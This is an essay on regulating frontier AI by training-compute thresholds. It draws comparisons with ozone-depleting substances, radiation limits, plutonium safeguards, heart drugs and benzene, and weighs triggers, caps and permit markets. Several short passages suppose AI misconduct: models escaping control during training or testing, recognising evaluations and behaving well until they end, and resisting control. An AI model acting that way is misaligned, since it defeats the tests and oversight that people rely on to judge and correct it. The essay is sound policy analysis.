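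European law also lets a provider rebut the presumption of systemic risk for its own model. ODPs have no close equivalent. A chemical company can subtract the CFCs it destroys, but it can't argue that its own emissions are harmless. A right to rebut makes more sense for AI because compute is such a rough proxy. But while providers have a strong interest in contesting the status of a harmless model above the threshold, they have none in volunteering a dangerous one below it. The Commission has to use its power of designation for those models, helped by a scientific panel that can alert it to risks.

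The rebuttal doesn't restore the link to harm either. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could therefore make a good case for exemption by showing that its model is well behind the leading ones. As the leading models improve, a model whose dangerous abilities haven't changed might even become easier to exempt.

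California's yearly review has much the same limitation. The Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature. Its criteria don't include a fixed level of danger, so it could recommend a higher threshold without showing that the newly exempt models were safe.

The closest AI equivalent to the treaty's science panels is the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts prepared its 2026 edition. The report reviews the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards but doesn't recommend policies, and none of the compute thresholds in law depends on its findings. Governments could link thresholds to the report by treaty or statute, but the experts would still have no formula to update. ODPs do have a formula, so when scientists raised CFC-11's lifetime from 45 to 52 years, they could immediately recalculate the values for other gases. Hong and colleagues estimated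 that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task, but nobody could work out what that implied for a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What compute keeps

Developers can still count training compute, estimate it in advance and let outsiders check it, because none of this requires a known link to harm. Counting methods give somewhat different totals, but Heim and Koessler conclude that the exact method isn't critical while compute grows so fast. When compute grows fourfold a year, an error of a factor of two equals about six months of growth.

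Training compute can give regulators early warning, which CFC regulators often lacked. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 about six years after emissions began to rise, when much of the gas was already in the air and more was in foam that will leak it for decades. A regulator who learns about a large training run before it begins can arrange tests, ask about security or prepare, even with no idea how likely the model is to cause harm.

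Heim and Koessler discuss risk estimates, capability tests, and "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. They regard all three as better proxies for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. A regulator who wanted to know about a model before it existed would still have to start with something like compute.

### Does a filter need all this?

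Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the comparison with ODPs sets the wrong standard. They want to use compute to identify which models need a closer look. That requires a sensible threshold, a way to find undeclared training runs, and some way to notice when the threshold has stopped working. It doesn't require a formula for offsets or a way to compare the harm per unit of compute from chatbots and protein models.

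This reply is mostly right, and Heim and Koessler also apply it to safeguards. They would let a compute threshold trigger precautions, as long as the developer can drop them if later tests show they're unnecessary. A threshold set too low would then waste money and time but do no lasting damage.

A threshold set too high is more worrying, because nobody tests the models below it and the error may go unnoticed. But a regulator can look for this error without a causal harm model by testing a sample of models below the threshold. If 50 models chosen at random all lack the dangerous abilities, the true share that has them is probably below 6 percent. With 1,000 models below the threshold, up to about 60 could still be dangerous. If the sample were 300 and all of them lacked the abilities, that figure would fall to about 10. The regulator could improve the search further by concentrating on models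 that score high on public tests or fall just short of the threshold.

Sampling of this kind would give compute thresholds a measured error rate, which they now lack. It would also show when algorithmic progress had made a threshold too high, because dangerous abilities would begin to appear in the sample. Neither result requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

The regulator would still have to decide which test results count as dangerous. GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network every time it had a full attempt. Its developer could restrict access, strengthen its monitoring or withhold the model, but whether it should depends on how much harm that ability would cause outside the test, which training compute doesn't measure.

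## How have other fields regulated by a count whose link to harm was uncertain?

Regulators of radiation, nuclear material, medicines and workplace chemicals have all relied on counts whose link to harm was uncertain. The reasons for the uncertainty differed. Radiation experts know that large doses cause cancer but can hardly measure the effect of small ones. Nuclear inspectors don't know how skilled a bomb-maker would be, although they understand how plutonium explodes. Cardiologists relied on a correlation that proved misleading, and an American agency that regulated workplace chemicals lost in court because it had not estimated the risk it wanted to reduce.

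### Radiation at low doses

Ionising radiation can damage DNA and cause cancer years later. Scientists measure the dose in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. Safety rules use sieverts, which also account for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. Some use rem, an older American unit equal to a hundredth of a sievert. For gamma rays, one gray is about one sievert.

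Most safety rules assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, all the way down to zero. This is the linear no-threshold (LNT) model:

relative rise in the cancer death rate = β × dose

Under this model every dose adds some risk, and half the dose adds half as much.

The main evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. In a 2026 proposed rule, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes the international radiation commission as saying that the survivors' deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays (mGy). Below that level, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers without any such exposure. Suppose a dose of 20 mGy raised that to 20.2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow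 about 630,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people until they all died. Halving the dose would roughly quadruple those numbers.

The largest studies are now approaching that size. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) followed 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, 28,089 of whom died of solid cancer. It estimated how steeply the death rate rises with dose, first from all the data and then from low doses alone.

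| Cumulative doses included | Rise in solid-cancer death rate per gray | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The workers' average dose was roughly 20 mGy, so the overall slope implies about a 1 percent higher rate of death from solid cancer at that dose. Below 20 mGy, the data can't rule out a protective effect or an effect almost eight times the overall estimate. Smoking probably doesn't explain the association, because the slope was still 46 percent per gray when lung cancer was excluded. But the slope was only 20 percent per gray for workers hired before 1958 and 122 percent for those hired later, perhaps because early radiation badges were less accurate. In *Low dose exposure to ionising radiation and cancer risk*,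 Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, considers the results consistent with the linear approach.

The linear model let the NRC choose a level of harm and work back to a limit, which no regulator can do with training compute. In 1991 the NRC set the limit for workers at 5 rem a year, so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. The limit for the public is 0.1 rem a year.

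A worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 sieverts. If the study's overall slope held at that dose, the worker's death rate from solid cancer would double, though the true rise may be smaller because the data curve downward at high doses. The average worker in the study received about a hundredth of that dose. One likely reason is that the NRC also requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are below the limit.

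### The order to reconsider

*Executive Order 14300* (Trump, 2025) blamed the NRC's risk models for holding back nuclear power and claimed that they "lack sound scientific basis". The order, signed on 23 May, told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead.

Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, partly on the theory that small doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC rejected them in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), finding no compelling evidence for that theory.

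In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the linear model and drop ALARA. It acknowledged that a straight line is too simple because cells repair some damage, but found no alternative that scientists agreed on and regulators could use. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded a safe threshold, if there is one, would be no higher than 1 rem. The annual limit for workers is five times that, so the NRC couldn't defend that limit as a dose that causes no cancer. In place of ALARA, companies would have to take more precautions as doses passed each of several fixed levels below the limit.

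According to WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to requiring drivers to obey the speed limit and also go as slowly as reasonably achievable. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that the NRC was right about the science but would let people receive higher doses to save the industry money.

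Lyman's objection follows from the model the NRC kept. If risk is proportional to dose, the limit isn't a safe level, and reductions below it still prevent some cancers. The NRC said its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the association Richardson and colleagues found at cumulative doses under 50 mGy, the amount a worker at the limit would receive in one year. The NRC has a better case on cost, because a small reduction in risk may not be worth what a company spends on it. But in its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the whole rule would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, not counting benefits it couldn't quantify, and it expects most existing plants to change little.

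Keeping the linear model may also protect the rule in court. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) points out that little new evidence has appeared since the NRC's 2021 review, so a reversal would have been harder to defend. The president's order required final rules by November 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC published a final rule on licensing hearings that month, but WXXI News had reported in August that the radiation rule might not take effect until early 2027.

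Compute regulators also have to extrapolate, but from much less evidence. Radiation experts estimate the curve between measured harm at high doses and zero added harm at zero dose. Nobody has measured a catastrophe at any level of training compute, and regulators worry most about models larger than any yet built. The possible error is also smaller for radiation, since even the highest slope in the table implies only about 8 percent more solid-cancer deaths at 20 mGy.

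### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. Its inspectors count in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

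These numbers come from the physics of the chain reaction. A neutron splits a plutonium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small piece of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to sustain itself. The smallest mass that can sustain it is the critical mass, which is about 10 kilograms for a bare sphere of plutonium-239 in its densest ordinary form.

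A bomb-maker can manage with less by surrounding the plutonium with material that reflects neutrons back, or by compressing it with explosives. At twice the density, neutrons travel half as far between collisions, so a sphere of half the radius is enough. It has an eighth of the volume at twice the density, and therefore a quarter of the mass:

critical mass ∝ 1 / density²

10 kg / 2² = 2.5 kg

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity. The US Department of Energy has said that 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for a bomb. In 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that an unsophisticated designer could get an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT from 3 kilograms, and a very skilled one from about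 1 kilogram. They argued that the IAEA should cut its figure to 1 kilogram, but the agency has kept it at 8.

The critics are right about the physics, but a lower number might not help inspectors much at large plants. If a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of plutonium between stocktakes and measures it to within 1 percent, the error can be as large as 10 kilograms. The accounts alone therefore couldn't reliably reveal a theft of 8 kilograms, let alone 1. Some material also sticks in pipes and filters, and the IAEA has to estimate how much using models that are less accurate than its usual measurements. For these reasons, inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

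The IAEA has a second unit, the effective kilogram, which puts different materials on a common scale. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. One significant quantity is about 22.5 effective kilograms for uranium enriched to 90 percent, 5 for uranium enriched to 20 percent, and 8 for plutonium. If all three amounts could make one bomb, the effective kilogram can't be an accurate measure of danger. It still works as an administrative trigger, because the safeguards rules count any site that uses more than one effective kilogram as a "facility".

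The IAEA's significant quantities resemble compute thresholds in that skill reduces the amount needed, whether through a better bomb design or a better algorithm. But physics sets a minimum for plutonium, so nobody can make a bomb from a few grams, while there is no known minimum amount of compute for a dangerous capability. Cochran and Paine's lowest estimate for plutonium is an eighth of the IAEA's figure, whereas the compute needed for a given capability may fall by more than a factor of eight in a single year. Anyone who has a model's weights can also copy them, which is impossible with plutonium.

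### Heart drugs that worked on the proxy

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. They also had a plausible explanation, because an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, and many doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

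The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987 to test this. The patients had survived a heart attack and averaged at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs to see whether they reduced the extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80 percent entered the main trial, so the drugs had already improved the proxy in everyone the trial compared. Researchers then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo.

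The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide groups early, in April 1989. In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues published the final counts, which covered an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3 percent died, compared with 3.5 percent on placebo, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

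Extra beats did correlate with death, but the correlation didn't show what would happen if doctors suppressed them. A damaged heart produces more extra beats and is also more prone to fatal rhythms, so the beats can predict death without causing it. The drugs also slow the electrical signals in the heart, and the leading explanation is that this made fatal rhythms more likely in damaged muscle.

Medical researchers call this kind of proxy a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing the treatment should not help them predict the outcome. CAST's surrogate failed this test because patients whose abnormal heartbeats were well suppressed still died at a higher rate on the drugs.

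A cap on compute would pass a similar test only if a model trained with a given amount of compute were equally dangerous whether its developer chose that amount freely or had to stay under a legal limit. This is doubtful, because a developer held below a cap has more reason to rely on distillation, reasoning training or extra computation when the model is used. Models just below the cap could then become more dangerous than models trained with the same amount of compute used to be.

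The causal evidence is stronger for compute than for extra heartbeats, though, because more compute improved performance in controlled experiments. A cap would therefore probably limit capability to some extent. It is less certain how the whole industry would respond, and whether that would reduce harm. CAST could answer the equivalent question for its drugs by assigning patients at random and counting deaths for ten months, but no government can assign AI companies to caps at random.

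### The benzene decision

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of the evidence of leukaemia came from workers with much higher exposures, and OSHA hadn't estimated how many people the old limit would harm. Its policy was to assume that a substance that causes cancer has no safe level, and to set the limit as low as industry could achieve. Industry groups challenged the new limit in court.

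On 2 July 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Supreme Court set aside OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, concluded that before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that workers faced a significant risk under the existing one and that the change would reduce it. For example, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA didn't need certainty and could use cautious assumptions that had reputable scientific support. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had left too much of the decision to the agency.

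Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. Later events gave his objection some support. In 1987, OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with an estimate of the risk. It estimated that exposure over a 45-year working life would cause 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and 10 at the new one. The risk at the old limit was 95 times the level that Stevens had suggested a reasonable person might call significant. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposures above the new limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths.

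Those estimates show that the agency could have made a reasonable one once a court required it. They too depended on extrapolating from higher exposures, so they don't prove the dissenters right about any particular number.

### Who had to prove what

The table compares the four cases before any comparison with compute.

| Case | Was the mechanism known? | Could researchers observe the outcome? | What followed the challenge? |
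| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-dose radiation | Mostly, but not how well cells repair small amounts of damage | Yes at high doses, barely at low ones | The NRC kept the linear model but proposed dropping ALARA |
| Plutonium | Yes | They could test bombs, but not count the ones that safeguards prevented | The IAEA kept the 8-kilogram figure |
| Heart drugs | Only in part, and the missing part was fatal | Yes, within months | The researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs |
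| Benzene | Only in part, though the link to leukaemia was clear | Yes, over decades | The court rejected the limit, and OSHA restored it with an estimate of risk |

The outcome of these challenges depended on who had the burden of proof as well as on what was known about the mechanism. The NRC wouldn't give up the linear model without a usable replacement, so its critics had to supply one. The Supreme Court put the burden on OSHA and struck down its limit, even though nobody had shown that 10 parts per million was safe.

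The compute thresholds now in law are less exposed to a challenge like the one over benzene, because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union wrote the numbers into the legislation, and the benzene decision interpreted one American statute about workplace safety. A US agency that imposed a cap under a statute worded like OSHA's would be more exposed. It might be able to show a significant risk from advanced AI by relying on expert forecasts, since Stevens allowed cautious assumptions. It would have more trouble showing that a cap at 10^26 operations would reduce that risk. OSHA could eventually produce its estimate because researchers had records of workers' benzene exposure and leukaemia deaths, but a compute regulator would have no comparable data.

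## Which uses of a compute limit survive without a causal harm model?

Most of the dispute over training compute is about whether regulators can use a FLOP count to choose which models to test. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks the count should be the only basis for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. How much a government needs to know about harm depends on whether it wants to test the models above the compute limit, forbid them, or make developers buy permits for them.

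### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. She headed the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* summarises her case for policymakers. Cohere had an interest in the outcome, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

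Hooker points out that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. The gap in compute is smaller, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, but by the usual rule of thumb Falcon still took about five times as much. Hooker adds that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Fixed limits work for blood alcohol or birth weight, where the underlying pattern hardly changes from year to year. She writes that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

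Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. Her examples show that compute ranks models badly, but a first filter doesn't have to rank them. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, even though reaching that number doesn't itself make a platform dangerous. Such a filter fails only if too many dangerous cases fall below the threshold. Hooker predicts that this will happen as small models improve, which is her best argument against using compute as a first filter.

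She would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, so that each year regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index that combines compute with other measures. Biological models would be compared only with each other. The EU defines its poverty line in a similar way, as 60 percent of the median income. Lawmakers would not have to keep revising the number, but a relative threshold measures a model's rank, not its danger. Regulators would still examine the top tenth if every model released that year were harmless, and if half were dangerous, most of those would go unexamined. The index would also need weights for its different measures, and nobody has a way to derive them from harm.

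Heim and Koessler discuss a simpler moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a record-breaking model would fall below the threshold after about 17 months, though it would be just as capable. That is acceptable if society has learned to cope with such models by then. It may not have, so Heim and Koessler would let regulators override any automatic rule.

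### Different thresholds for different decisions

Heim and Koessler argue that, in general, cruder measures should have less burdensome and less final consequences. Compute can justify notification, tests and temporary precautions, such as protecting a model's weights against theft while it trains. They make an exception for a few very large firms, proposing that compute alone should be enough to require big cloud providers to check who their customers are.

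*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) assigns different roles to three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold picks out models for scrutiny. A capability threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, determines when a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable, and with what probability. For example, under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

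Koessler and colleagues would mainly use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a government decided that the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths must stay below 1 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put that risk at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities. By this calculation, which doesn't use training compute, models with those capabilities would put the risk over the limit unless safeguards brought it back down.

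The estimates are weak, though, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They are stricter about compute. A cap on training compute defines the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, and they say compute shouldn't be used that way.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, takes much the same view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It says compute thresholds are "at best used as an initial filter" and regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise. The Forum's members would have to obey any stricter rule, so their agreement with the academics is not strong evidence.

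A broader survey found similar views and a split between industry and everyone else. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The 166 who took part rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about training compute | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| It should not be used alone to determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
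| Companies above a threshold should do additional risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Companies above a threshold should notify the government | 0.65 |
| Some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |

Using compute to select models for scrutiny got an average score of 0.79 from experts outside the private sector and −0.17 from those inside it. Private-sector experts made up only about a fifth of those who gave their sector, so the −0.17 is imprecise. The survey ran in September and October 2024, as the first reasoning models were appearing, so opinions may have changed since. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask directly about a ban on training above a certain size.

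### What a trigger needs

Using a compute limit as a trigger makes sense if dangerous models are more common above the limit than below it and false alarms impose little burden. Neither condition requires estimating the expected harm of a training run.

Suppose that by the end of 2028 developers have released 5,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, and that testing a model costs $5 million. (All three figures are invented.) *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by then, and testing those would cost $825 million.

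| | Cost of testing | Dangerous models found | Cost per dangerous model found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test every model | $25 billion | 20 | $1.25 billion |
| Good filter | $825 million | 16 | $52 million |
| Poor filter | $825 million | 4 | $206 million |

Even the poor filter finds dangerous models at a sixth of the cost of testing everything, but it misses 16 of the 20, so a government that relied on it could be making a terrible mistake. Testing a random sample of models below the compute threshold would show whether compute is a good filter or a poor one.

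Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using compute as a filter, testing only the models above a threshold and restricting only those that fail. It argues that measuring dangerous capabilities directly, as critics of thresholds want, would mean testing every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. If the models above the threshold passed, the government could raise it before the next generation arrived.

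That last step relies on danger appearing first in the models with the most compute. Transformer wrote that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most compute, but GPT-5 later overtook GPT-4.5, probably with less. A government that raised the line above GPT-5's compute after finding GPT-4.5 harmless would have missed the more capable model. Transformer suggests adding a clause, which it admits is a fudge, to cover any model with capabilities similar to those above the line, as versions of California's SB 1047 did. The clause would cover GPT-5 only if somebody had measured its capabilities, and the filter was supposed to decide which models to measure. Public test scores could help, because they cost regulators almost nothing.

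False alarms can be expensive too. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so a $5 million test would add about 70 percent to that cost, compared with 7 percent for a run of 10^26. A trigger at 10^25 therefore needs either cheaper tests or a quick way to exempt plainly harmless models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year, which would strain regulators who had to check all the results.

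A model can also change after it passes a check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, so a developer can alter a model substantially without adding much to its FLOP count. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported a new check whenever a developer releases a new version, giving the idea an average rating of 1.30. Under that rule, compute would determine whether the regulator checks a model in the first place, and later changes to the model would trigger further checks.

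### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes applying the main duties to companies that spend a great deal on AI research and development, regardless of the size of their largest model. Much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its weights and uses unreleased models.

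The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 supports rules for companies, because a rule about a single model's training compute might not have addressed the weak isolation and poor monitoring at OpenAI. A rule for companies would also have covered both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and a developer couldn't avoid it by distilling a large model into a small one.

Spending is even weaker evidence than compute about any particular model. A rule based on spending might miss a small company that builds a dangerous biological model for a few million dollars or fine-tunes someone else's open model. Large companies might also move their research into affiliates, so the law would have to count a corporate group as one company. California already combines the two approaches by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with both a large enough training run and high enough revenue. It could extend some of those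 duties to developers that meet either condition. That would cover a rich company that avoids large training runs and a poorer one that makes them, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Like a compute trigger, a spending trigger needs no causal model of harm. It requires only that dangerous models come mostly from big spenders. It could plausibly be used alongside a compute trigger, because the two miss different things.

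### What a cap needs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, would have been just within the limit, but GPT-4 almost certainly would have exceeded it.

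A cap has to sit at a level that its supporters believe is safe, and it has to come down as algorithms improve. Suppose MIRI's cap was meant to hold capability at what 10^24 FLOP can achieve today. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, the cap would have to be about 4 × 10^21 after five years:

10^24 / 3^5 ≈ 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A single A100 chip, running at 40 percent of its top speed, can do that in about a year. If the factor is 6, the cap falls to 1.3 × 10^20, or twelve days on the same chip. Inspectors can find a data centre, but they would struggle to find every chip in the world. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. If this slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.2 a year, the cap would need to fall only to about 4 × 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest another reason for hope, since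 they found that much of the past progress in algorithms helped large runs far more than small ones. But the cap would now also depend on controlling ideas, which are harder to count than chips.

Defenders of a low cap argue that it should leave a wide margin because nobody knows where the danger begins and a catastrophe might be irreversible. Critics answer that the same reasoning would justify any cap, however low. If ignorance justifies a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it seems to justify 10^23 too, and eventually one low enough to restrict training on a laptop.

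The critics are right that a government can't choose a cap from ignorance alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it values avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion and that each tenfold cut in the cap would cost $500 billion a year in lost benefits. Each cut is then worth making only if it lowers the yearly risk by at least 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. Someone might believe that a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would do this and that a cut from 10^23 to 10^22 would not, but they would need a reason to think that the risk falls off somewhere between those levels.

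Experience supplies part of that reason. People have used models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP for years, and none has caused a catastrophe. A defender can say that a much lower limit would give up a lot of benefit to avoid models that have proved tolerable. This is a reason not to keep lowering the limit until it covers a laptop, but it creates a problem for MIRI's number, because models above 10^25 haven't caused a catastrophe either. To justify 10^24, a defender has to appeal to a safety margin for better algorithms, untried training methods, and harms that take time to show. A tenfold or hundredfold margin is defensible on those grounds, but a defender can't calculate which is right, and the difference could cost the industry a great deal of money.

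A temporary freeze at the size of the largest training run so far would need less justification. Its supporters would only have to believe that larger, untried runs are riskier than past ones and that the extra time would be useful. Better algorithms would still allow more capable models within the limit each year, so the freeze could slow capability growth but not stop it.

Koessler and colleagues would presumably object that capability tests are a better basis than compute for forbidding anything. Supporters of a cap can answer that a model has to be built before it can be tested. If it could escape control during training or testing, or could recognise the tests and behave well until they were over, the decision to release it would come too late. A cap on compute is crude but applies earlier, so people who doubt that tests will give reliable warning may prefer it, while people who trust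 the tests have little reason to want one. Better knowledge of the relation between compute and average harm wouldn't settle the main disagreement, which is about whether the tests are reliable.

### Does 1987 count as a precedent?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole, so supporters of an early limit on AI can cite it as a precedent. How well it fits depends on whether the uncertainty is about the size of a harm or about how the harm would happen.

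In 1987 the uncertainty was mostly about how much ozone would be lost. Chemists knew how chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences kept changing its forecast, but every version predicted a loss. The case for controlling CFCs didn't depend on explaining the ozone hole.

For AI, uncertainty about the mechanism varies by harm. Researchers have watched models break into simulated networks, so they know broadly how a capable model could help a hacker, but are unsure how much harm would follow. This resembles the situation in 1987 fairly closely. For a permanent loss of human control, informed people disagree about whether the later steps would happen at all. Some think very capable systems would tend to resist control, while others think developers would notice and fix the problem. The 1987 precedent is weaker here because it shows that governments can sensibly act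 before they know how large a harm will be, but not that they can sensibly act before they know whether a proposed chain of causes is real.

The ozone hole, however, supports precaution. Chemistry that scientists had missed made the damage worse than they had forecast, and a government that waited for a complete mechanism would have acted too late. But unknown mechanisms can also make a precaution harmful, as happened with the heart drugs. People remember the treaty as a model of precaution partly because it turned out well.

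Hooker classes compute thresholds as precautionary policy and says that such policies need scientific support, citing the benzene decision among her examples. That demand is reasonable for a cap on compute but too strict for a threshold that triggers testing, since one purpose of testing models is to produce the evidence she asks for.

The treaty's timetable is a better guide than its date of signature. Governments began with moderate limits and tightened them as evidence arrived. They could do this because chlorine builds up over decades and no single year's production could ruin the ozone layer. A compute regime that began with notification and testing would follow the same pattern. But defenders of a cap are right that if one training run could cause an irreversible disaster, a gradual approach might leave no chance to tighten the limits afterward.

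### Buying and selling permits

The most ambitious use of compute is as a currency. Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, proposes that a regulator limit the total compute for high-stakes training runs and give out tradeable permits. A developer would need more permits per operation if independent evaluators judged its work riskier:

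permits needed = risk multiplier × training compute

Christoph hopes that this permit scheme would give companies a financial reason to improve safety. A developer with strong safeguards would get a lower multiplier and could sell the permits it no longer needed. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating unprofitable.

The multiplier would have to weight operations by their expected harm, as an ozone depletion potential (ODP) weights CFCs by the ozone they destroy. Suppose developer A has a multiplier of 0.5 and developer B has one of 2. If A cancels a run of 10^26 FLOP, it frees 5 × 10^25 permits, which allow B to perform 2.5 × 10^25 more operations. The trade leaves expected harm unchanged if B's operations are four times as dangerous as A's. If they are 40 times as dangerous, this legal trade adds ten times as much expected harm as it removes.

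Carbon markets largely avoid this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it. Like any quota in FLOP, the scheme also works only if harm rises in proportion to compute. Developers would also need their permits before training, when there is no model to evaluate. A regulator could set a provisional multiplier based on a company's security and past conduct, then adjust it after testing, but by then the company would already have trained the model.

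Christoph recognises some of these limits. He writes that "compute is not harm", would keep evaluations and incident reports alongside the permits, and expects trouble from developers who split their runs to stay below a threshold. He compares the multipliers to the risk weights used to set how much capital a bank must hold, which are also imperfect, and concludes that an imperfect price is better than none. But bank regulators can check their weights against long records of loan defaults, and nobody has a comparable record for training runs.

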